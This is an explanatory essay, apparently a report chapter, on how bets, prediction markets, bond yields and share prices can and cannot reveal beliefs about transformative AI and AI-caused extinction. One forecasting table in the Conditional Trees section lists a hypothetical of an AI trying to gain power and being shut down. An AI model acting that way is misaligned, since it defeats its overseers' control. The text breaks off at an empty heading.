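The translator could trade with someone who owns many AI shares and would be five times richer if AI arrived. At any price between 8 and 46 cents, both would think they had a good deal, even though they agree that the probability is 30%. The price within that range depends on how much money each side brings. The formula applies to small trades, and the range narrows as they trade more. Once the translator owns enough Yes contracts, she no longer expects to be poor if AI arrives, so she stops paying more than 30 cents.

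Demand for insurance distorts prices less in most markets. If farmers bid up a contract on frost, a fund with no crops can sell to them until the price is back near the probability. But transformative AI would change almost everyone's income, including the fund's investors', so there may be no outsider to correct the price.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models demand for insurance in the stock market. In its main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50%, but the owners of private AI companies gain so much that a typical household's consumption falls by 25%. Households can't buy shares in those companies, so they buy publicly traded AI stocks as partial insurance. If the advance has a 1% chance of happening each year and carries no risk of extinction, investors pay twice as much per dollar of dividends for AI stocks as for other stocks.

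Under Chen's assumptions about how strongly households dislike risk, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to a household after its loss. By the formula above, that household would pay about 58 cents for a contract with a 30% chance of paying out. His figures are illustrations, not estimates. He discloses that AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, and that one proposition, on whether households would block AI development, is wrong as written.

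In a bet between Holden Karnofsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, either an economic boom or a collapse could change what the winnings are worth. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000. Both amounts are adjusted for inflation, and Caplan is the judge.

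If a dollar always had the same value to him, Karnofsky would break even at a probability of one in six, or 17%. But if he expects any extreme outcome to be the boom, and his income to quadruple with it, a dollar will be worth a quarter as much to him when he wins, so he needs a probability of at least 44%. If he expects it to be the collapse, and his income to halve, 9% is enough. Karnofsky hasn't decided which is more likely, so nobody can work out from the odds how likely he thinks an extreme outcome is.

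### When nobody can collect

In the extreme case of extinction, a winning Yes contract is worth nothing because everyone is dead, so *a* is zero and the formula gives a price of zero for any probability below 100%. A rational trader would sell Yes at any positive price, because she keeps the money if humanity survives and has no use for it if everyone dies.

In practice she would also consider the interest she could earn elsewhere while she waits. If the wait is five years and bonds pay 4% a year, selling Yes beats buying a bond only when the price is above about 18 cents, or above 2.4 cents if the exchange pays 3.50% interest on her position. The probability of extinction doesn't affect either threshold, because both the bond and the contract are worthless to her if the world ends. A reader therefore couldn't infer anything about the danger, even from a price of 15 cents.

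A trader might still buy Yes to resell it after alarming news, but that is only a bet on how worried other traders will become.

The same problem can affect contracts that don't mention extinction. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will sign a treaty on AI, and a one-in-three chance of extinction if they don't. If she bets that they will sign, she would be dead in a third of the cases where she loses, so the lost stake wouldn't matter to her. With these numbers, the toy model in *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives a price of 60 cents instead of 50. Market prices would tend to overstate the chance of anything that makes extinction less likely.

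*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that people are irrational about the risk of disasters and that a market does little to correct this. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 1% will both probably see nothing happen for ten years, so neither learns from losing money. The paper considers this a larger problem than uncollectable bets, since many disasters would leave survivors or unfold slowly.

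### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017 Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet on human extinction. The person who expects the world to end is paid first, while he can still spend the money, and pays back more if he is wrong. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are alive on the surface of the Earth on that date.

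Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% a year. The bet is therefore a loan to Yudkowsky at about 5.5% above inflation, and he doesn't have to repay it if the world ends. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

A reader can infer very little about Caplan's beliefs from the terms of the bet. If he would otherwise have saved the $100 until 2030, the end of the world would have wiped out his savings too. He should then take the bet whenever he trusts Yudkowsky to pay and can't earn 5.5% elsewhere, even if he thinks the world will probably end. If he would otherwise have spent the $100 at once, and a dollar in 2030 is worth as much to him as a dollar in 2017, he should take the bet only if he thinks the chance of survival is at least 50%. So at most, a reader can infer that he put the chance of doom below about half. We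 know from Caplan's writing, not from the terms, that he found Yudkowsky's fear fanciful.

We can infer even less about Yudkowsky from the bet. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how it differs from any other loan. A mortgage wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either. If a bank would lend to Yudkowsky at 4% above inflation, he should borrow from the bank however likely he thinks doom is. But if his only alternative is a credit card at 15%, he should take Caplan's offer even if he thinks doom is impossible.

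Yudkowsky wrote in the same comments that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on the game of Go and one on the presidential election. He joked that he was using Caplan's streak of winning bets to save the world.

Another reader said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives. The payout comes only when both of them are alive to settle it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if that outcome has a 1% chance. If a dollar would then be worth a fifth as much to him, he breaks even at 5%.

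### Why the later bets pay more

According to Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he made the bet with a second person, Greg Colbourn, in 2026. He paid Colbourn $250 and will get $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Doubling money in less than four years means a return of at least 19% a year. The implied interest rate has more than tripled since the 2017 bet because the two men reused the old deadline and the old factor of two with less time left, so the increase doesn't show that the market's fear of AI rose as much.

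Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, who put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes the terms. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn or his heirs owe Grilo €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. This is equivalent to a loan at about 21% a year above inflation. Grilo, who planned to give his winnings to animal welfare, calculated that the bet would beat investing in shares if he had at least a 60% chance of being repaid.

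Colbourn put the chance of doom before repayment at about 50%, so he expected to roughly break even. Several people told him he could borrow more cheaply. At 10% interest, a €10,000 loan would cost about €14,200 to repay. He replied that banks had turned him down because his income was irregular, and that his cryptocurrency loans cost about 10% and might become more expensive. He mainly wanted publicity, to show that he was serious, but he also thought money for PauseAI would do far more good in 2024 than twice as much in 2028. One commenter objected that betting for publicity makes all such bets a worse guide to what people believe.

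Caplan treats the lack of borrowing as evidence that AI doomers don't take their own view seriously. If they did, he thinks, they would borrow massively to enjoy the last few years, and he has never met one who claims to be doing so. This argument works against someone who is almost certain of doom by a particular date. But someone who puts the chance at 50% has an even chance of having to repay the debt, and may care more about preventing the disaster than about spending more before it.

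Financial behavior in general is also hard to interpret. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that a young person who expects the world to end in 2040 has no reason to save for retirement, but most people who don't save just fail to plan ahead. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich also has a reason not to save.

### Play-money markets on doom

Manifold's users can set up markets on extinction itself, since a play-money market costs little to create. On the forum LessWrong, Kendiukhov advertised a set of markets on AI doom. Two of them are on whether Yudkowsky will ever claim to be more than 50%, or more than 90%, sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. These are better designed than a market on extinction, because traders would still be alive to collect their winnings if he made the claim.

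Other markets are on questions such as how AI will kill everyone, if it does. A commenter objected that traders can't benefit when their shares in such a market resolve to Yes, so the markets are "mana-weighted polls". Traders with larger balances have more votes, and a trader who cares about her balance has a reason to vote No whatever she thinks.

One remedy is to cancel the market before the deadline and return everyone's mana, which removes the reward for betting on No. In September 2024, Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* listed an ordinary market on AI wiping out humanity by 2030 at 7%, and a version that would be cancelled in 2027 at 12%. The ordinary market's lower price is consistent with the reward for No holding it down, but the two markets may have had different traders, and little money was bet in either.

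In Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed*, users submitted explanations for why humanity had survived, such as worldwide coordination to slow AI down, and traded on them for about a week. The creator then canceled the market, which reversed every trade. In 2060 a moderator is supposed to undo the cancellation, put everyone's mana back where it was, and have experts grade each answer from 0 to 100%.

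This is effectively a conditional contract, since it counts only if humanity survives. Traders can collect in every case where their answer matters, and because their mana is returned, they don't have to wait about 36 years to use it. But returning the mana also removes the pressure to be right before 2060. One trader complained that the design had no consequences for bad answers, whereas in an open market the price moves with the news and traders can lose mana along the way. The creator called it a "weird experiment" and wasn't sure it had produced much insight.

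### Will anyone be there to pay?

If humanity dies out or Manifold closes before 2060, nobody will grade the market's answers, and users will keep only bragging rights and any bonuses for submitting interesting answers. When real money is at stake, the risk that a bet will never be settled lowers what people will pay for it. A reader of Caplan's post thought the most important uncertainty in his bet with Yudkowsky was whether both men, or their estates, would remember to settle it in 2030. If Caplan thinks he has an 80% chance of receiving his $200 if the world survives, his expected return in that case falls from 5.5% to 3.7% a year.

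Another reader noted that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower depends on his views about AI. Someone who becomes convinced that the end is near has less reason to keep money for repayment. If the lender demands that he set the money aside, the bet loses its point, because he would receive €10,000 to spend while locking up at least €20,000 that he could have spent instead.

Colbourn ran into this problem when he offered to bet up to $250,000. He considered using his house as security, but somebody told him a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. An escrow agent would have to be trustworthy and would tie up his money. A program on a blockchain would need collateral worth far more than the bet, in case cryptocurrency prices crashed. In the end he relied mostly on his reputation.

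An exchange makes sure the winners of ordinary contracts get paid by holding both sides' money from the start, but transformative AI might disrupt the exchange, the banks or the currency. If traders put the probability of transformative AI at 30%, and think the exchange has a 70% chance of paying if it arrives and is certain to pay if it doesn't, a Yes contract that pays a dollar is worth 21 cents to them and a No contract is worth 70. The two together cost a dollar but are worth only 91 cents. These traders would buy neither contract when Yes is priced between 21 and 30 cents, even if tying up their money cost them nothing and a dollar always had the same value.

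### Nearer signs and other currencies

One response is to bet on an early sign of transformation, one that would appear while money still mattered and the loser could still pay. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. The odds imply a 20% chance that MacAskill's side wins, if a dollar is worth the same whichever side wins.

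The bet's terms avoid several of the problems with growth contracts. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so recovery from a recession doesn't count. The bet settles as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, but if growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the third official estimate. The population figure counts only humans, even if statisticians someday include AI systems.

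A sign of this kind distorts the price much less than full transformation does. If winners are 15% richer and the value of a dollar falls in proportion, a contract with a 30% chance would cost 27 cents, compared with 8 cents under full transformation. The 20% implied by the bet would become a break-even probability of about 22%, or about 30% with the stronger dislike of risk that Chen assumes. The distortion would also be larger if a 15% rise led people to expect to be far richer within a few years.

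MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or a similar cause, so their value depends on how much good the charity could do with them once AI was already transforming the economy. If the charity could do more with the money then than now, he might accept the bet at a probability below 20%.

The bettors have not put any money aside, so they give up no interest while they wait, and the no-trade band disappears. In exchange, they rely only on a promise to pay, which the terms call an "honor commitment backed by reputation". Ho would owe $200,000 if he lost.

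Instead of dollars, bettors could also stake units that keep their value because each is worth a fixed share of average income. If average income rises fivefold, each unit pays five times as many dollars, which exactly offsets the fall in what a dollar is worth to someone whose own income also rises fivefold. The most that person would pay for the contract would then equal the probability. The translator's price would be further from the probability than with a dollar contract, because she would receive five times as many dollars just when each was worth twice as much to her. She would pay up to 0.81 units for a 30% chance of receiving one unit.

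For disasters that some people would survive, Robin Hanson suggested a market in places in a shelter. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a refuge in a mine, with years of food and a permanent population of hunter-gatherers and technicians. A ticket gives its holder a place there for a certain period and stays valuable until very near the end. Organizers would sell the tickets years ahead, and some would be valid only if a stated event had just happened, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. Traders would pay more for such a ticket if they thought the event was likely to lead to war.

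But the price of a refuge ticket would also rise if the event became more likely, so Hanson would sell matching tickets to an ordinary resort. A resort ticket gains value only from the event, while a refuge ticket also gains from the danger that follows. *Compare Refuge, Resort* adds that trading one kind of ticket directly for the other would roughly cancel the effects of interest rates and general wealth. Such a trade would not remove the risk that a holder arrives too late or that the staff refuse to let her in. One of Hanson's readers expected those in power to confiscate the tickets as soon as a crisis began.

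A refuge ticket would be a poor way to bet on the kind of AI that Yudkowsky fears. The ticket is valuable only if the refuge protects the people inside, and an AI capable of killing everyone on the surface could probably also find and kill people sheltering in a mine.

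## Do bond and share prices already say how likely transformative AI is?

An event contract gives a distorted probability when the event would change what a dollar is worth. The price of a long-term bond depends on that same change, because the buyer gives up spending today to spend decades from now. Bond markets are also far larger than any prediction market. The US government has about $31.8 trillion of tradable debt outstanding (Richter, 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*). Some economists have therefore tried to infer what investors think about AI from existing prices.

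### Why expecting AI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people who expect to be much richer in 20 years, or dead, have little reason to save. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise to attract enough of them. Expecting either a boom or extinction should therefore raise long-term rates.

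The standard relation is

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *g*/*σ*

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Impatience, *ρ*, is the return people want for putting off spending even if they will be no richer later. The yearly chance of extinction is *δ*, which Chow and colleagues include in *ρ*. The last term, *σ*, measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. It equals 1 if utility is logarithmic, which means that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With impatience of 1% and growth of 1%, the real rate is 2%. With growth of 30%, which is how the paper defines transformative AI that goes well, it is 31%.

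Uncertainty about growth has the opposite effect, because people save more when things might go badly. If growth has a variance of *V*, the rate falls by *V*/(2*σ*²). With logarithmic utility and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rate falls by half a percentage point.

The three economists first made their case in a 2023 forum post, *AGI and the EMH*. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. Because 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low at the time, the economists concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong.

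### The evidence for the link

Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so they didn't have to guess investors' inflation expectations. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, the economy tended to grow faster in the 10 to 20 years after real yields were high. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to rise and fall together.

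They also used professional forecasts from 89 countries of growth over the next ten years. When forecasters expected growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the measure, and by 0.53 points on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates.

Most of the evidence on how life expectancy affects saving and education comes from individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on whole populations facing a shared danger, such as nuclear war, is limited and mixed.

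Chow and colleagues list exceptions to the theory. If people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbors, a boom that makes everyone richer gives nobody a reason to save less. The same is true if AI keeps creating new things worth buying, so that an extra dollar stays valuable to the rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that "economic growth" isn't really one thing. In these cases a boom wouldn't raise rates, though a risk of extinction still would.

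### What a 10% chance does to a bond

Suppose impatience is 1% a year, utility is logarithmic and consumption grows 2% a year. The real yield is then 3%, and a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years costs *e*^(−0.03 × 30), or 40.7 cents.

If everyone becomes certain that growth will jump to 30% a year in ten years, average growth over the 30 years is (10 × 2 + 20 × 30)/30, or 20.7%, and the yield rises to about 22%. The bond's price falls to 0.15 cents, because its owner will be so rich when it pays that the money will matter little to them.

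If investors see only a 10% chance of the jump, the bond's price is 0.9 × 40.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 36.6 cents, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Its yield is −ln(0.366)/30, or only 3.35%.

| Chance of 30% growth from year ten | Price of the bond | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.7 cents | 3.0% |
| 10% | 36.6 cents | 3.35% |
| 25% | 30.5 cents | 3.95% |
| 50% | 20.4 cents | 5.3% |
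| 90% | 4.2 cents | 10.6% |
| 100% | 0.15 cents | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of transformative AI has a small effect on a bond's price because the bond keeps its full value in the other 90% of cases. Even if AI made a dollar completely worthless, the price would fall by only 10%, which over 30 years adds about a third of a percentage point to the annual yield. Assuming faster growth, or that people care less about extra money once they are rich, wouldn't change this limit. A 10% chance of extinction before the bond pays would have the same effect, so a reader couldn't tell from the yield which outcome investors had in mind.

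An appendix to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats interest rates as evidence that investors think transformative AI is improbable. Interest rates are reasonable evidence that investors don't think it is nearly certain, but we can't use them to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance. In this example, those chances give yields of 3.03% and 3.35%, and nobody knows what the yield would be without AI to within a third of a percentage point.

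### What yields are now

US inflation-linked government bonds, called TIPS, yielded 2.78% a year above inflation over ten years and 3.19% over 30 on 23 November 2026, according to Trading Economics figures in a German market report, *US-Anleihen* (2026). *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that four days earlier the government sold ten-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002. At the end of 2021, the 30-year TIPS yield was −0.6%.

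In the example above, which assumes normal growth of 2%, a yield of 3.19% would mean a 5.5% chance of explosive growth. If normal growth is 1.75%, the same yield means a 12% chance. If it is 2.25%, the yield is lower than it should be even with no chance of explosive growth. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of normal growth, which economists can't predict to within a quarter of a point 30 years ahead.

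Larger probabilities are harder to reconcile with today's yields. A 50% chance adds about 2.3 percentage points, so the yield without AI would have to be 0.9%. That is possible, since investors accepted much less in 2021. A 90% chance would require a yield without AI of about −4.4%, which is very hard to believe. If the standard theory is right and investors agreed with the most confident AI forecasters, yields should be far above 3%.

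The yield's 3.8-point rise since 2021 started from an artificially low level. Richter explains that the Federal Reserve was buying a large share of all TIPS during the pandemic, and that the yield took off when it reduced and then ended those purchases. The whole rise therefore can't be taken as evidence that investors have changed their minds about AI. If AI did explain all of it, the chance of explosive growth would have gone from zero to about two thirds.

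Public debt is the usual explanation for the more recent rise. Mint's *Inflation isn't causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* attributes 92% of the increase in ten-year yields since late February 2026 to real yields rather than expected inflation. The government owes $40 trillion and sells more than $230 billion of long-term bonds every quarter. Private investors, who care more about the price than central banks do, now hold about 75% of the debt, while a decade ago they held roughly half. They also want a higher term premium, the extra return for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones.

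Companies' borrowing to build data centers also contributes to higher yields. By May 2026 the big technology companies had issued more than $300 billion of bonds. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compared the effect to an increase of more than 10% in the supply of long-term government bonds, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"*. A Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion in AI investment over five years. Borrowing on this scale would raise yields even if investors expected AI to be no more revolutionary than the railroads, or if the companies were wrong about AI.

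Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI raises or lowers the natural interest rate, which is the rate that suits the economy in normal times. Governor Michael Barr has raised his estimate of it slightly because he expects AI to increase productivity and the demand for capital. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, thinks AI will hold down prices, which would allow lower rates.

Many estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines four of them, all based on daily bond prices with the term premium removed. The two economists added up how much each estimate changed in the three days around each piece of news. News about government budgets accounted for about 20% of the rise, which is probably on the high side because they chose budget events generously.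 Around AI news, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Federal Reserve meetings explained none of the rise either, which the economists call a puzzle.

The AI events are releases of new models, so the method would miss the effects of a company announcing a large bond sale on another day, or of gradual changes in what investors believe. But the result counts against the simple story that each new model convinces investors explosive growth is closer and pushes yields up.

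### Yields fall when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, had already found falling yields around model releases. The latest version of their paper, from July 2026, covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2025. They measured yields on ordinary government bonds and TIPS from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside experts had sometimes tried the model by then.

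Andrews and Farboodi checked whether this could be luck by drawing random dates from the same years 5,000 times. After they corrected for having tested many bonds, the *p*-value for the 15 days on either side of a release was 0.04, which means that random dates would give changes at least as large about 4% of the time. For the longer window it was 0.13, so that result could easily be chance.

They then sorted the releases using Metaculus's question on the first general AI system, the one that requires a model car. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group (*p* < 0.01 for the shorter window) and did not change significantly around the second. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI. Dropping any single release or adding controls for other economic news made little difference.

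The main weakness is that the releases come so close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, and every trading day of that year was within 30 trading days of a release. The regression used to separate the overlapping effects has to assume that each release moves yields in a similar way. The study by Christensen and Rudebusch isn't independent confirmation, because it relies on the same kind of dates in nearly the same years.

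If the effect is real, it is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predict for good news about AI. In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or so much abundance that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that comes to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly chance. Both are hard to believe. For the chance to fall by 2.93 points, investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, which is equivalent to 59% over 30 years, and few investors talked as if they expected that in 2022.

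A lower risk of extinction can't be the whole explanation. It would raise the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds by the same proportion, since neither would be worth anything after extinction. But among bonds with maturities of about nine years or more, ordinary ones gained more, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation.

Other economists think good news about AI can lower yields without making anyone pessimistic about growth. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI enriches people who own shares and threatens everyone else's wages, so people who depend on wages want safe savings. The safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Ricardo Caballero gets a similar result because the rich save more of any gain and have to put the money somewhere.

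Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question the pessimistic reading. They argue that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt easier to repay, so government bonds become safer and investors accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this in the price of insurance against a US default and found no clear pattern around the releases.

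Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that bond yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their owners can run, and rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. This fits the explanations based on who gets the money, since the profits from a closed model go to fewer people. However, the study covers few events, and splitting them into open and closed releases leaves even fewer in each group.

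These models weaken the argument from low yields. If AI can raise growth to 11% while the safe rate falls to zero, investors could be confident of rapid growth even when yields are 3%, though they would have to expect most bond buyers to miss out on it.

### Why share prices are harder to read

The share prices of companies such as Nvidia or Google might instead show how likely investors think transformative AI is. *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* uses the example of a 10% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Anyone who believed in that chance would want to own shares in the leading AI companies, because such an AI could do every job better than a person and its owner could earn a large share of world output. If these shares aren't extremely expensive, investors presumably don't believe the chance is that high.

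The chance of transformative AI is hard to infer from a share price, because the price also depends on how much the company would profit from it. If hopes for AI add $1 trillion to a chip maker's value, investors might see a 50% chance that the company will be worth an extra $2 trillion, or a 10% chance that it will be worth an extra $10 trillion. Its value could also rise because a shortage lets it charge more for chips this year, even if neither the chance of transformative AI nor the profit from it has changed.

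Chow and colleagues give several reasons why the people who profit from transformative AI might not be the shareholders of today's public companies. A private company might build it first. The government might take the company over, or the company might have promised to give away profits above some limit, as OpenAI had at the time. If the AI kills everyone, shares are worth nothing, so a higher chance of transformative AI can lower their price. Demand for insurance can raise the price of AI shares, as it does in Chen's model, even if investors don't expect AI to be especially profitable.

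Faster growth doesn't necessarily raise share prices in general. A company whose dividends grow at *g* forever is worth its next dividend divided by *r* − *g*. With logarithmic utility, *r* − *g* equals the rate of impatience, 1%, so the company is worth 100 times its next dividend whether growth is 2% or 30%. When growth is faster, future profits are much larger, but investors discount them at a much higher rate. If people are less willing to move spending between years, so that *σ* is 0.5, the same increase in growth cuts the company's value from about 33 times its next dividend to about three times.

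Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting response in either the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around model releases. Because so many effects could cancel out, we can infer very little from this about what investors thought.

### Have investors thought about it?

The most obvious objection is that bond prices can't reflect a view that bond investors don't hold. Share prices are good predictors of profits because thousands of analysts study companies for a living, but very few people at pension funds are employed to judge whether the economy might grow by 30% a year in the 2040s.

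Chow and colleagues call their argument the best existing evidence from outside the AI field, but they treat it as one model to weigh with others and don't claim that markets must be right. Interest rates would respond even if only professional traders thought about AI. If markets are wrong about AI, Chow and colleagues estimate that traders could easily make $1 trillion from American government bonds alone, so at least some traders should be looking for such a mistake.

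That argument is persuasive if the error is large, but the error could be small. If investors ignore AI completely and the true chance is 10%, a 30-year bond in the example above costs 40.7 cents when it should cost 36.6. A trader who bets against it gains about a third of a percentage point a year. The ten-year real yield at auction rose by more than that between July and November 2026, for reasons nobody has fully explained. Hardly anyone would spend years researching AI for such a small, uncertain gain.

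Expecting doom makes people save only a little less, because they will still want their savings if they survive. Someone who sees a 10% chance of dying, for example, still saves for the other 90%. This is another reason why the effect on yields is small. Some people doubt that expecting doom reduces saving at all, since savings matter only to those who survive, but the formula already allows for this.

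Another objection is that few investors can make a bet that lasts 30 years. The forum post replies that a trader doesn't have to wait that long. She can borrow a long-term bond, sell it, and buy it back at a lower price once other people take AI more seriously. If they came to see a 50% chance of explosive growth next year, the bond in the example would lose half its value, and she would collect her profit while money was still useful to her.

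But as with reselling a long event contract, she is betting on when other people will change their minds. If Andrews and Farboodi's results hold, a trader who made this bet shortly before the releases that most impressed forecasters would typically have lost money over the next few weeks. Over a longer period she would have done very well. The 30-year bond the government sold in August 2020 was trading at about 48 cents on the dollar by July 2026, according to Richter, mostly because inflation surged and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

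## Can shorter or self-settling questions replace the long one?

Long event contracts pay out late, rely on disputed definitions and leave traders unsure what the payout will be worth. Bond yields are too imprecise to replace them, so forecasters have looked for other substitutes. Some would use questions that settle within a few years, and others would let forecasters or a later judge settle the question. The methods that come closest to solving all three problems pay people for agreeing with each other, whether or not they are right.

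### Near-term questions that would change the forecast

If few people will wait until 2100 for an answer, a market can instead cover earlier events that would change their minds about 2100. Choosing those events is hard, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), written for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a method for choosing them. Its long question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a human population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause.

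The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named events along the way, often one each by 2030, 2050 and 2070, and explained how much each would change the estimate. The result is a "conditional tree", with a new forecast at the end of every branch. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with resolution criteria, then shortened the list using quick forecasts that took about a minute per question. Eight superforecasters and 11 AI experts then gave more careful forecasts on the remaining questions.

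A question scores well if its answer is likely to change the long forecast a lot. McCaslin and colleagues measure this as the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If *u* is the forecast today, *c* the chance that the event happens, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ the forecasts with and without it, the score is

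(*H*(*u*) − *c* × *H*(*u*₁) − (1 − *c*) × *H*(*u*₀)) / *H*(*u*)

The table lists some of the average scores.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the danger | 6.34% | not surveyed |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
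| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it has tried to gain power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, making it safe looks very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and aligned with human values | 0.37% | 14.71% |
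| By 2030, an AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | 0.27% | 0.15% |

The question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life ranked first among the 2030 questions in both groups. But the superforecasters' average depends on one person, whose score was 25%. Without her, the average would be about 0.5%. She gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise her forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. If it didn't happen, as she expects, she would lower her forecast only to 0.05%.

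The main survey had so few forecasters that none of the differences between its questions was statistically significant. The evidence for the method as a whole is better. On average, the interview questions for 2030 scored nine times as high as popular AI questions from Manifold and Metaculus (*p* = 0.025), though again only eight people judged them.

The experts cared most about whether anyone would manage to align AI, while the superforecasters cared more about visible harm. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split between people who worry about AI and people who don't. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests this happens because people divide up the future in different ways, so an event central to one person's reasoning may play no part in another's. One set of near-term markets might therefore fail to change the minds of half the audience.

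A more basic weakness is that these markets would estimate how likely the events are, but not how much each event should change the long forecast. Superforecasters thought on average that fast revenue growth would make extinction 2.5 times as likely, and nothing that happens by 2030 can show whether 2.5 was right. The institute posted its four most informative questions on Metaculus, each with one forecast of extinction if the event happens and another if it doesn't. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), that series runs until 2100.

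Forecasters also may not know how they will react to the answers. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, before any of the 2030 deadlines had passed, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to. Their list of questions is about extinction, so a market on transformative AI would need new interviews and a new list.

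### Linking computing costs to AI

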